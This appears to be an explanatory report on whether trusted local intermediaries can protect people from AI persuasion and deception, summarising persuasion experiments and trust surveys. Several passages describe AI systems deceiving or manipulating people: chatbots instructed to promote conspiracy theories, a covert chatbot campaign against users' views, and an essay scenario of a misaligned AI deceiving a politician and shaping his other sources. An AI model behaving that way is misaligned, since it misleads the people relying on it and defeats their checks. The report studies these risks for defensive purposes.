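# Trusted local intermediaries as a defense against AI-driven persuasion and deception

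## What is a trusted local intermediary, and how could one protect people?

A trusted local intermediary is a person or group that helps people who already know them judge information from a wider source. Librarians, pastors, neighbours and bank tellers sometimes do this, mostly without thinking of it as part of their role. AI systems can now hold convincing, individually tailored conversations with very large numbers of people at once, so whether these intermediaries can protect others from persuasion and deception has become a practical question.

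Suppose a 78-year-old retired woman gets a text message in her bank's name, and then a call. The caller, an AI system with a patient, human-sounding voice, mentions the branch she uses. It tells her that thieves have got into her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one by five o'clock. She hangs up, walks to the library where she has borrowed books for twenty years, and asks the librarian whether this sounds right. The librarian isn't an expert on fraud, but can read the message calmly, find the bank's real number on the back of the woman's card, and sit with her while she calls it. An intermediary like this may be valuable less for what they know than because the person already trusts them and can reach them the same afternoon.

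Friends and family are the largest group of intermediaries and the least trained. Librarians answer strangers' questions as part of their job, and many already work with the people whom fraudsters target. The American Library Association (2026) reports that 73% of US public libraries partner with organisations serving older adults. Clergy see the same people every week and often hear early about a bereavement or a debt. Mentors play a similar role for young people, as do civic volunteers for members of a union, tenants' group or neighbourhood association. Bank tellers and other frontline staff fit the definition more loosely, since a customer may know the branch better than the teller, but they deal with customers at the moment money is withdrawn or sent.

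Trusted local intermediaries are one small part of what researchers call societal resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience as a society's ability to carry out a three-step cycle of adapting to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that alignment, the effort to make AI systems themselves behave as intended, is only one of the defenses a society needs, and that resilience is the most neglected. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, so evidence and practice may soon be more neglected than funding.

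### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communication, whether or not the content is true. A chatbot persuades a voter if it gives them accurate figures about a local tax proposal and they change sides as a result. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. PEN America's *Exploring How to Build Community-Level Resilience Against Disinformation* cites a robocall that voters received before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, which used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The call deceived listeners about who was speaking, whatever else it said.

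Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through pressure, flattery or concealed motives, and it doesn't require false statements. A shopping assistant could manipulate a man by inferring from his messages that he is recently widowed, praising his taste, keeping him talking late into the evening and recommending products on which its operator earns an undisclosed commission, even if everything it says about the products is correct.

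The distinction matters because each calls for a different kind of help. A phone call to the bank can expose a deception, but it does little for the widower, who would benefit more from a friend asking why he keeps buying things. If the persuasion is honest and the argument is good, an intermediary who talks someone out of it hasn't protected them. Many scams mix all of these. For example, the call to the retired woman contains a lie about her account and sets a five o'clock deadline to stop her from thinking about it.

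### Four ways of helping

An intermediary can make true information more credible. Suppose the bank had mailed the woman an accurate warning about "safe account" calls and she had thrown it away as junk. She might have taken the same warning seriously if it had come from the librarian. Researchers use the term "source effect" for the part of a message's influence that comes from who delivers it, with the content held constant. This way of helping depends entirely on the source effect, which works just as well for someone passing on a falsehood.

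An intermediary can also interrupt a harmful decision later, when the person is about to pay, sign or send something. A pause, a question about who is asking for the money, or a call to a number the scammer did not supply may be enough, without the intermediary having to win an argument. But the intermediary can help only if the victim mentions the matter or the intermediary notices it, and scammers often tell their targets to keep quiet.

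Teaching prepares people before anyone tries to deceive them. A librarian might run a class on how voice cloning works months before a learner gets a call that uses a cloned voice, and may never hear about the call. If the learner remembers the lesson, it can protect them when nobody else is present, including in a private conversation with a chatbot. The class does little good if the learner forgets it or becomes suspicious of everything.

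The slowest of the four kinds of protection is keeping a person from becoming isolated. PEN America, a free-expression organisation, lists social isolation among the conditions linked to disinformation and warns that addressing false claims alone may be less effective. Someone with a weekly lunch, a choir and a talkative neighbour has several chances to mention an odd phone call, while someone without them may have only the caller to talk to. None of these people need to know anything about AI to help, though that makes their protective effect hard to measure.

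### The two-step flow

The idea that media reach most people through other people goes back to a study of the 1940 US presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town during the campaign. Lazarsfeld's later co-author Katz (2022) recalled in *His Master's Voice* that few voters changed their minds, and that those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. The researchers suspected that these influential acquaintances followed the media more closely than the people they influenced. They therefore proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to "the less active sections of the population" (quoted from *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz's 1957 review of the early research).

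The Ohio evidence relied on people's own reports of being influential or influenced. For *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld therefore sought out both people in a conversation. They asked women in Decatur, Illinois, about food, fashion, films and politics, then asked for the names and addresses of the people the women had talked to, so that interviewers could contact them too. Different people were influential on different subjects. Young women influenced older women on fashion, and husbands influenced their wives on politics.

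A later study of how doctors in four Midwestern towns took up a new antibiotic bears more directly on protection. Doctors first heard about the drug from company representatives, then exchanged opinions with colleagues and used journal articles as confirmation. Prescribing followed the usual curve of a spreading innovation among doctors whom at least one colleague named as a friend, but not among isolated doctors. Contact with peers evidently changed what doctors did with information, though here it sped up adoption of a product that a company was selling.

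Katz listed several revisions to the original model. Two steps are probably too few, not everybody belongs to a network, and the roles of influencer and influenced are mostly interchangeable. Influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors, which favours neighbours over officials. Influential people can also lead resistance to change. These points describe how influence spreads and don't imply that opinion leaders filter out falsehoods. The research also predates media that can hold a conversation. A chatbot can reach people directly and talk with them as only a friend could in Decatur, so applying the model to AI is an inference.

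### Whom people say they trust

Surveys give some idea of who could fill the role. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* covers US attitudes to 21 occupations in December 2025, and Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans’ Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026) gives the same poll's figure for clergy. Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) covers Britain but omits librarians, so their figure comes from the *Veracity Index 2023* (2023). The public relations firm Edelman (2026) surveyed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries. The figure for friends and family comes from a 2023 Economist/YouGov poll that PEN America used in designing its own programme.

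| Group | Share | Place and date | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 92% | Britain, November 2025 | Trust to tell the truth | Ipsos |
| Nurses | 75% | US, December 2025 | High or very high honesty and ethics | Gallup |
| Librarians | 86% | Britain, November 2023 | Trust to tell the truth | Ipsos |
| Doctors | 85% | Britain, November 2025 | Trust to tell the truth | Ipsos |
| Doctors | 57% | US, December 2025 | High or very high honesty and ethics | Gallup |
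| Friends and family | 65% | US, 2023 | Trust most for election information | Economist/YouGov, via PEN America |
| Neighbours | 64% | 28 countries, October–November 2025 | Trust | Edelman |
| Clergy | 27% | US, December 2025 | High or very high honesty and ethics | Good Faith Media |

The level of trust depends heavily on the question. Christian Today's *'Sorry, Rev...we just don't trust you'* reports two older Ipsos surveys. In one, 55% of Britons trusted clergy to tell the truth. In the other, which asked respondents to rate trustworthiness from 1 to 5, British clergy scored only 33%. Rankings within one survey are therefore safer than comparisons between surveys. All the occupational figures are also limited here because pollsters ask about clergy in general, while a parishioner consults a particular priest. Someone who thinks poorly of the profession may well think highly of their own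 pastor.

Surveys show high trust in librarians, but the evidence is patchy. Miller, in the *Pocahontas Times*, quotes older Pew Research Center figures in which 78% of Americans trusted information from their local library, compared with 82% for family and friends. The Texas Library Association's *Texans strongly support public libraries according to new poll* reports 89% trust, but that poll asked about librarians' ability to choose materials for the community, not their advice about a suspicious call. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports significantly more trust in local government than in national government, which an average of 40% of people trust. Being local doesn't guarantee trust, however, since British respondents put local councillors near the bottom of the Ipsos list.

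Trust has been shifting towards people close to home. When Edelman asked how events of the past five years had changed respondents' trust, neighbours, family and friends had a net gain of 11 points, while national government leaders had a net loss of 16. But in the same survey, seven in ten respondents were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone whose values, background or information sources differed from their own. Views of professions also differ by party. In the Gallup poll, Democrats rated high school teachers 40 points more favourably than Republicans did, and Republicans rated clergy 15 points more favourably than Democrats did. A town that relied on one kind of messenger would therefore fail to reach many of its residents.

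Surveys disagree about where AI systems fall in this order. In Ipsos (2026), 23% of respondents across 31 countries called AI chatbots trustworthy, against 58% for doctors. But participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* trusted chatbots to act in their best interests more than they trusted faith or community leaders, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. That project used panels of about 1,000 people each in 2025 and asked about best interests, while Ipsos asked about trustworthiness, which may explain some of the gap. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

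People can also trust friends and family without relying on them for information. PEN America presents the 65% as the share who trust friends and family most on elections, but Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse* (2026) reports that in March 2026 only 6% of US adults named friends, family or acquaintances as their main source on voting. News media was the most common answer, at 37%. Pew's *Getting news from family, friends and neighbors* reports that 72% get local news from these people at least sometimes, but only 14% do so often. Most people, then, seem to get information elsewhere and discuss it with people they know. An intermediary who checks claims fits this pattern better than one who supplies the information.

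A trusted person can still be wrong. *Crisis of Trust 2026* (DiResta, 2026) discusses a Reuters survey in which 38% of respondents said they would check doubtful news with a source they trust. The Americans among them most often named CNN, Fox News and the BBC. DiResta describes this kind of checking as "checking with your team". A neighbour who shares someone's friends, feeds and grievances may also confirm an error in good faith.

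### How researchers measure protection

PEN America's programme measured its participants' confidence, so it is unknown whether it made anyone harder to deceive. Over nine months it trained 501 "trusted messengers", mainly in Phoenix, Miami and Dallas, to encourage someone close to them to broaden their news diet. Their average rating of how prepared they felt for such conversations, on a scale of 1 to 10, rose from 6.31 before the workshop to 8.18 after it, then slipped to 7.26 within two weeks. PEN America estimates that about 1,300 conversations followed, but it surveyed only the messengers, not the relatives they talked to.

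In a stronger design, researchers also take the same measurements from a control group of people who do not get the programme, or get it later. If researchers assign people at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how cautious they were to begin with. Because neighbours talk to one another, researchers often assign whole villages, bank branches or libraries instead of individuals.

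Suppose a county offers a class on avoiding fraud to 1,000 randomly chosen older residents, and 400 attend. Over the next year, 8% of those offered the class lose money to a scam, compared with 10% of residents who weren't offered it. The difference is 2 percentage points (pp), the unit for a gap between two percentages. In a press release, the same result might appear as a 20% reduction, since 2 is a fifth of 10.

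Those 2 pp are the intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between people offered a programme and people not offered it, whether or not they took part. Comparing the 400 attenders with everyone else would be misleading, because people who attend a fraud class are probably more careful already. If the offer did nothing for those who stayed at home, the effect on attenders was 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 pp. The county can use the 2 pp figure to judge what its offer achieved, and a resident can use the 5 pp figure to estimate what attending might do for them.

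Researchers measure attitudes and test scores on different scales, so they often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD, which is small by convention. If the scores follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

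Lessons about false information should also be measured by discernment, the ability to rate true claims as true and false ones as false. A simple way to calculate it is to subtract the average accuracy rating of false claims from that of true ones. Suppose a class rates true headlines at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40, a gap of 30. If the ratings fall to 55 and 25 after the lesson, the gap is still 30. The class has only learned to doubt everything more, though the drop for false headlines would look like success on its own. The retired woman would then distrust both the scammer and her bank when it calls to warn her.

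Even a careful trial gives direct evidence only about the threat it tested. If a librarian's class helps people spot phishing emails written by humans, that is only indirect evidence that it would help them against a chatbot that adapts to each reply. Few trials so far have tested whether a trusted person can protect people from a persuasive AI, so most of the case for intermediaries rests on indirect evidence like this.

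## How persuasive is AI compared with people?

In typed conversations between strangers, leading AI systems now change opinions more than any group of people that researchers have tested against them, including world-champion debaters. The lead is recent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that the chatbots of late 2024 and early 2025 shifted views on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage about as much as videos of human advocates did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models in August 2025. Americans either watched a campaign video or talked with a chatbot, both arguing for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The video raised support by about 14 percentage points and the chatbots by about 20.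 But a video lasting a minute or less can't respond to viewers, so AI still had to be compared with people in live conversation.

### Laypeople, champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a 0–100 scale. A website then paired them at random with a human persuader or an AI system, without revealing which. The pair exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the listener rated the position again. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about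 a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online survey workers to experienced debaters and professional canvassers. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

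| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on listeners | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The researchers found no individual human persuader who clearly matched AI. They estimated the best one in the first two experiments at 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for AI. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the human groups. In most of their conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and AI still outperformed them in those conversations by 6.0 pp. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue.

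### Strangers and friends

Every persuader in these experiments was a stranger to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among their limitations and write that AI's advantage "may not extend to persuaders their audience already knows and trusts". This is the most important gap in the evidence on trusted local intermediaries. A canvasser who has had 10,000 conversations is skilled but has no history with the listener. These results can't show how well the librarian would do, since she is less practiced at persuasion but the retired woman has known her for twenty years.

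The conversations were also in text, which suits AI. To keep out AI-written answers, the researchers stopped participants from pasting text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. People may do better face to face, although the team cites earlier studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive.

Protecting someone from an AI's persuasion is also a different task from out-arguing the AI. Listeners heard from only one persuader in each conversation, so the experiments did not test whether a person could reverse a change of opinion that an AI had just caused, or whom a listener would believe if the two disagreed. The experiments show that AI is better than strangers at changing opinions, which is only weak evidence that it would also be better than a friend.

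### Claim density

AI's lead over human persuaders seems to come mainly from how much it can write. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to send a 54-word reply, while AI sent 294 words in less than a second. Its longer replies had room for more factual statements, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, a measure called claim density.

To test whether volume was responsible, the researchers made one version of the AI write at human length and speed, with a target of 51 words after a 92-second wait. Its claims dropped to about 12 per conversation, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 pp. That made it about as persuasive as the debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp and a margin of error of less than 2 pp. Listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it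 understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

Forty-three of the debaters who managed this tie had returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant, and the unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 pp. Since eight hours of coaching didn't make champion debaters as persuasive as the unrestricted AI, a short course won't do it for a pastor or a bank teller.

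Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of claims, because the restricted AI also differed in length and speed. Chen and colleagues also found that an instruction to persuade with information, which earlier research had rated the most effective, gave no overall benefit in their 2025 experiment. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 percentage points to 13. Telling a model to use facts doesn't directly test the effect of the number of claims, but more information evidently doesn't help every model.

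If AI persuades through volume, an intermediary doesn't need to match it. A friend may remove much of AI's advantage by getting someone to close the chat, pick one claim and look it up. This is an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down the AI but didn't test slowing down the listener.

### False claims work too

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive in these experiments. Listeners whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

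The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, so truth gave no clear advantage. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments worked better than the built-in safeguards. This reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and the chatbot remained about as good at arguing against conspiracies.

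The remaining 4.6 points show why checking individual facts may not be enough. The chatbot could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A librarian who looked up each statement might find nothing false and miss that the conclusion was wrong.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when the researchers asked them to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions. Age, religiosity and political identity were not reliably linked to how much people's beliefs changed, so a programme aimed only at gullible older people would miss many of those at risk.

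Correction worked well in the first study. After the misleading conversation, participants had another in which an AI told them about the deception and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended lower than it had started. But this correction came within minutes, from a system that knew which claims were false, while a neighbour who hears about the conversation a week later would be responding late and without that knowledge.

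The neighbour may not hear about the new belief. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to a chatbot. Chatbots that increased belief in a theory had little effect on people's willingness to share posts supporting it. Talking to a friend is less public than posting, but people may well keep some of their new beliefs to themselves.

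### From opinions to actions

AI also outperformed professionals at persuading people to donate. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders came from a canvassing firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (about 7p), and AI increased it by 21.3 points (about 21p). The AI had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

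*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which AI tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

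The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found that the ones that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 pp. The strategy that raised signing most, by 23.7 pp, let the AI mix information with emotional appeals, concrete plans for acting, small commitments that grew larger, and the prospect of later regret. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

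The researchers compared only 15 combinations of model and conversation style in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, so they could have missed a weak link between opinions and actions. Even so, claim density seems to explain how AI changes minds but not how it gets people to act. An intermediary who checks facts may therefore do little for someone whom a chatbot is pressing to act on what they already believe. Encouraging that person to pause before acting might help more. The experiments also involved low stakes, such as part of a £1 bonus, so they can't show how well AI would persuade people to hand their savings to a scammer.

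### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinions disappears within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same policies 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave.

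More of the persuasive effect survives over shorter periods. In the 2025 comparison of chatbots with videos, Chen and colleagues found that both kept a little over half of their effect after five weeks. Fading therefore protects people's beliefs better than their decisions. One conversation with a chatbot probably won't change someone's politics permanently, but a persuader who wants a vote or a payment needs the effect to last only until the person votes or sends the money.

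The effect of an intermediary's advice may fade too. If the effect of a skilled stranger's arguments is nearly gone in ten months, a single warning from a librarian may not last much longer, although people may better remember advice from someone they see every week.

### Reach and attention

Most of these experiments paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. In ordinary life, an AI must first get someone to talk about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they secretly changed its instructions for some users. For the next eight weeks, it argued against those users' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever a conversation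 offered a natural opening.

Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points.

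The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of that group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot was also instructed to be discreet and to bring up basic income no more than once in a relevant conversation. A company could make its chatbot more blatant, but users might notice and leave.

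Getting people to join a persuasive conversation is not easy either. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for talking to it, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 typed at least two messages. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. A mediocre message can therefore have more influence than a brilliant one if far more people see it.

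These limits apply mainly to mass persuasion. They are less reassuring when the persuader picks a target and contacts them first, as a scam caller does, or when a lonely person already spends hours a day talking to a chatbot.

### Could AI become far more persuasive?

Some people who study AI risk expect future systems to persuade in ways that a 14-minute chat can't reveal. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI system falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is working against them. The politician also hears from the chief of staff that the adviser has been absent a lot, reads a critical think-tank report and receives angry emails from constituents. The AI has influenced much of this evidence. When the politician asks for arguments against the claim, the AI gives only weak ones. It has been right about many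 surprising things before, so the politician has no particular reason to doubt it.

This scenario seriously challenges the case for trusted intermediaries because the AI influences them too. Consulting the chief of staff, normally a sensible precaution, would here produce a correlated error, a mistake that a person and their adviser both make because the same source misled them.

The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen, but the US military and many political staff already use it. The second is that people resist beliefs that don't serve their interests. The essay argues that trusting a highly capable adviser usually will serve their interests, and that politicians who stop to double-check everything may lose to rivals who don't. The third is that somebody will expose the lie. The essay points out that false beliefs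 have often survived correction, and that an AI that summarises someone's news can hide or distort the correction. A competing AI might reveal the deception, but only if it had both the motive and the opportunity.

This argument rests on a scenario, not measurements, and deliberately assumes hostile AI systems and no countermeasures. Its conclusion is narrower than the title may suggest. The author thinks such systems could persuade most people of something slightly outside normal opinion, but doubts that they could make anyone believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

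One argument for scepticism, made in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, is that humans evolved under pressure to avoid manipulation, so a party they don't trust should have no easy way to change their behaviour. In support, the essay cites small effects from political canvassing and estimates that only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) adds that even with widespread AI use, most people will follow little political news, which makes lasting changes in public opinion hard to achieve. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) raises the possibility of hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

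Claim density gives another reason to expect diminishing returns. In the data from Hackenburg and colleagues, multiplying the number of claims by a given factor brought roughly the same gain in persuasion each time. Tripling the number from about 12 to 37 raised persuasion by around 4 percentage points. If that pattern continued, the next 4 points would take more than 100 claims in a single conversation, which is probably more than most people would read. The petition experiments suggest that AI could still influence people in other ways.

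The evolutionary argument applies only to parties that people don't trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* also suggests that friends and partners influence people much more than strangers do, and that most persuaders are limited by how little time they can spend with each person. An AI companion or assistant doesn't have that limit. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people will treat AI as a stranger or as a trusted adviser.

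There is little evidence on whether people come to trust an AI adviser more over time. In the first four weeks of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The chatbot's later attempts at persuasion had little effect, at least partly because the subject seldom came up. None of these experiments followed people who had relied on an AI adviser for years, or whose friends and colleagues all consulted the same one. If AI does gain that kind of trust, the most useful intermediary may be someone who doesn't get their information from it.

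## Does it matter whether the message comes from someone you know?

Who delivers a message seems to matter more for getting someone to act or listen than for convincing them of a claim. In the 2018 US midterm elections, reminders from friends appear to have raised turnout far more than reminders from organisations did. But when researchers change only who people think wrote a message, it often shifts opinions by about the same amount.

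### Reminders from friends

Outvote was a phone app that helped people remind their friends to vote. Users put contacts in a queue, and the app opened a ready-made message to each one, which the user could edit and send. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment hidden in the app. From August 2018 until election day, whenever a queue held at least five people, the app gave each of them a 5% chance of being skipped. About 5,000 users queued 500,000 contacts and sent about 132,000 messages. The researchers used public voting records to compare turnout among people the app had skipped and people it hadn't.

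The app skipped some people without telling users, which kept the messages natural. Telling users whom to text would have been simpler, but they might have had to text a boss or an ex-boyfriend, and the researchers would have been measuring the effect of something closer to spam. The hidden design made the data messier, because many users gave up partway through long queues and others noticed that a friend was missing and added them again. Only 29% of the people the app didn't skip received a message, and 13% of those it did skip received one anyway.

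Matching friends to voting records was also difficult, because a phone may list a friend only as "Alice". The researchers kept only people whom two separate methods had matched to the same voter. They also dropped anyone beyond the 103rd place in a queue, the cut-off they calculated would give the most precise estimate. This left 27,464 people. Turnout was 75.9% among people the app had skipped and 78.9% among the rest. Adjusting for age, past voting and other characteristics reduced the gap to 2.09 percentage points.

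That gap is the intention-to-treat effect. For people who received a message because the app hadn't skipped them, the estimated effect was 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3).

### Estimating the effect on people reached

The effect of the county's fraud class on people who attended was the effect of the offer divided by the share who attended. The Outvote calculation needs one more step because some people in the comparison group also got messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that volunteers list 20,000 friends and a computer randomly assigns half of them to get a message. In the message group, 40% actually get one, compared with 15% in the comparison group. Turnout is 62% in the message group and 60% in the comparison group, so the intention-to-treat effect is 2 percentage points.

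Only 25% of friends (40% minus 15%) got a message because of the assignment. If the assignment affected turnout only through the messages, those friends must account for the whole 2-point difference, so the effect on them is 2 ÷ 0.25, or 8 points.

Dividing by 0.25 also magnifies the uncertainty. With 10,000 people in each group, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which becomes 5.6 points after the division. The 8-point estimate therefore has an interval from 2.4 to 13.6 points. Even a trial with thousands of participants can produce an imprecise estimate if the assignment changes what happens to only a small share of them.

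The Outvote study had the same problem. For about a quarter of the people analysed, getting a message depended on whether the app skipped them, and the skipped group contained only 1,454 people. The 8.3-point estimate also leaves out friends whom users would have texted regardless of what the app did, and these may well include some of their closest friends.

### Friends compared with organisations

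Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports a much larger experiment from the same election. The non-profit Vote.org texted randomly chosen voters in a trial with about 7.1 million people. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points.

Comparing 0.25 with 8.3 would exaggerate the advantage of friends, because 0.25 is an intention-to-treat effect, averaged over everyone assigned to get a text, while 8.3 is the effect on people reached. The intention-to-treat effect in the Outvote study is 2.09 points, about eight times as large as Vote.org's. The gap is wider among people reached. Schein and colleagues note that automated systems often deliver texts to more than 90% of their targets. At that rate, Vote.org's effect on people reached would be about 0.28 points, and even the low end of the Outvote interval is four times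 that.

This is still indirect evidence that friendship made the difference. The Outvote experiment compared a friend's message with no message, and nobody randomly assigned voters to hear from a friend or a stranger. People whose friends download a voting app may also respond differently from the voters on Vote.org's list. Schein and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been large because the appeal was personal, the recipient knew the sender, or the recipient didn't want to disappoint the sender, but they didn't test these explanations.

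Personal wording probably isn't the main reason, since about 98% of the messages used the app's default text or a close variant. But the most common default began by saying the sender was reminding all their friends to vote, which an organisation can't credibly say. Social pressure also mattered in the Vote.org trial. Katherine Haenschen, one of the trial's researchers, told Northeastern Global News that effective messages had to refer to the social side of voting and mention Election Day. Only telling people to vote early changed when they voted but not how many did.

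Some familiarity with an organisation may help as well. In VoteAmerica's *2018 November election warm sms program evaluation*, one text to people who had already used the sender's voting tools raised turnout by 0.47 percentage points, and another raised it by 1.02. Texts to people without that history had effects of about 0.2 to 0.3 points, according to VoteAmerica's *2018 cold sms overview*. People who seek out voting tools are probably easier to mobilise anyway, so the difference may have little to do with the sender.

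### What strangers can do

Strangers can also change people's minds. In deep canvassing, a canvasser has a longer doorstep conversation than usual, asks the voter about their own experiences and encourages them to imagine another person's position. Broockman and Kalla tested this in South Florida (*Durably reducing transphobia*, 2016). Fifty-six canvassers talked to voters for about ten minutes each, which reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Transgender and non-transgender canvassers were both effective. The conversations also increased support for an anti-discrimination law, and the increase persisted after the researchers showed voters arguments against the law.

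That last result is closer to protection than anything in the turnout studies, because the voters kept their view when they faced opposing arguments. But the canvassers had persuaded them of that view, and the opposing arguments didn't come from an AI that could reply to the voters.

A stranger who merely seems like a peer can be more effective than one who seems like an expert. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) recruited 2,893 Black and White American men who had no college education and had not had that season's flu vaccine. The men watched short videos about the vaccine. Some Black participants saw a Black actor in a white coat and stethoscope, while others saw one of the same actors in a plain short-sleeved shirt. The script was the same in both versions, so the design isolates the effect of the source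 unusually well.

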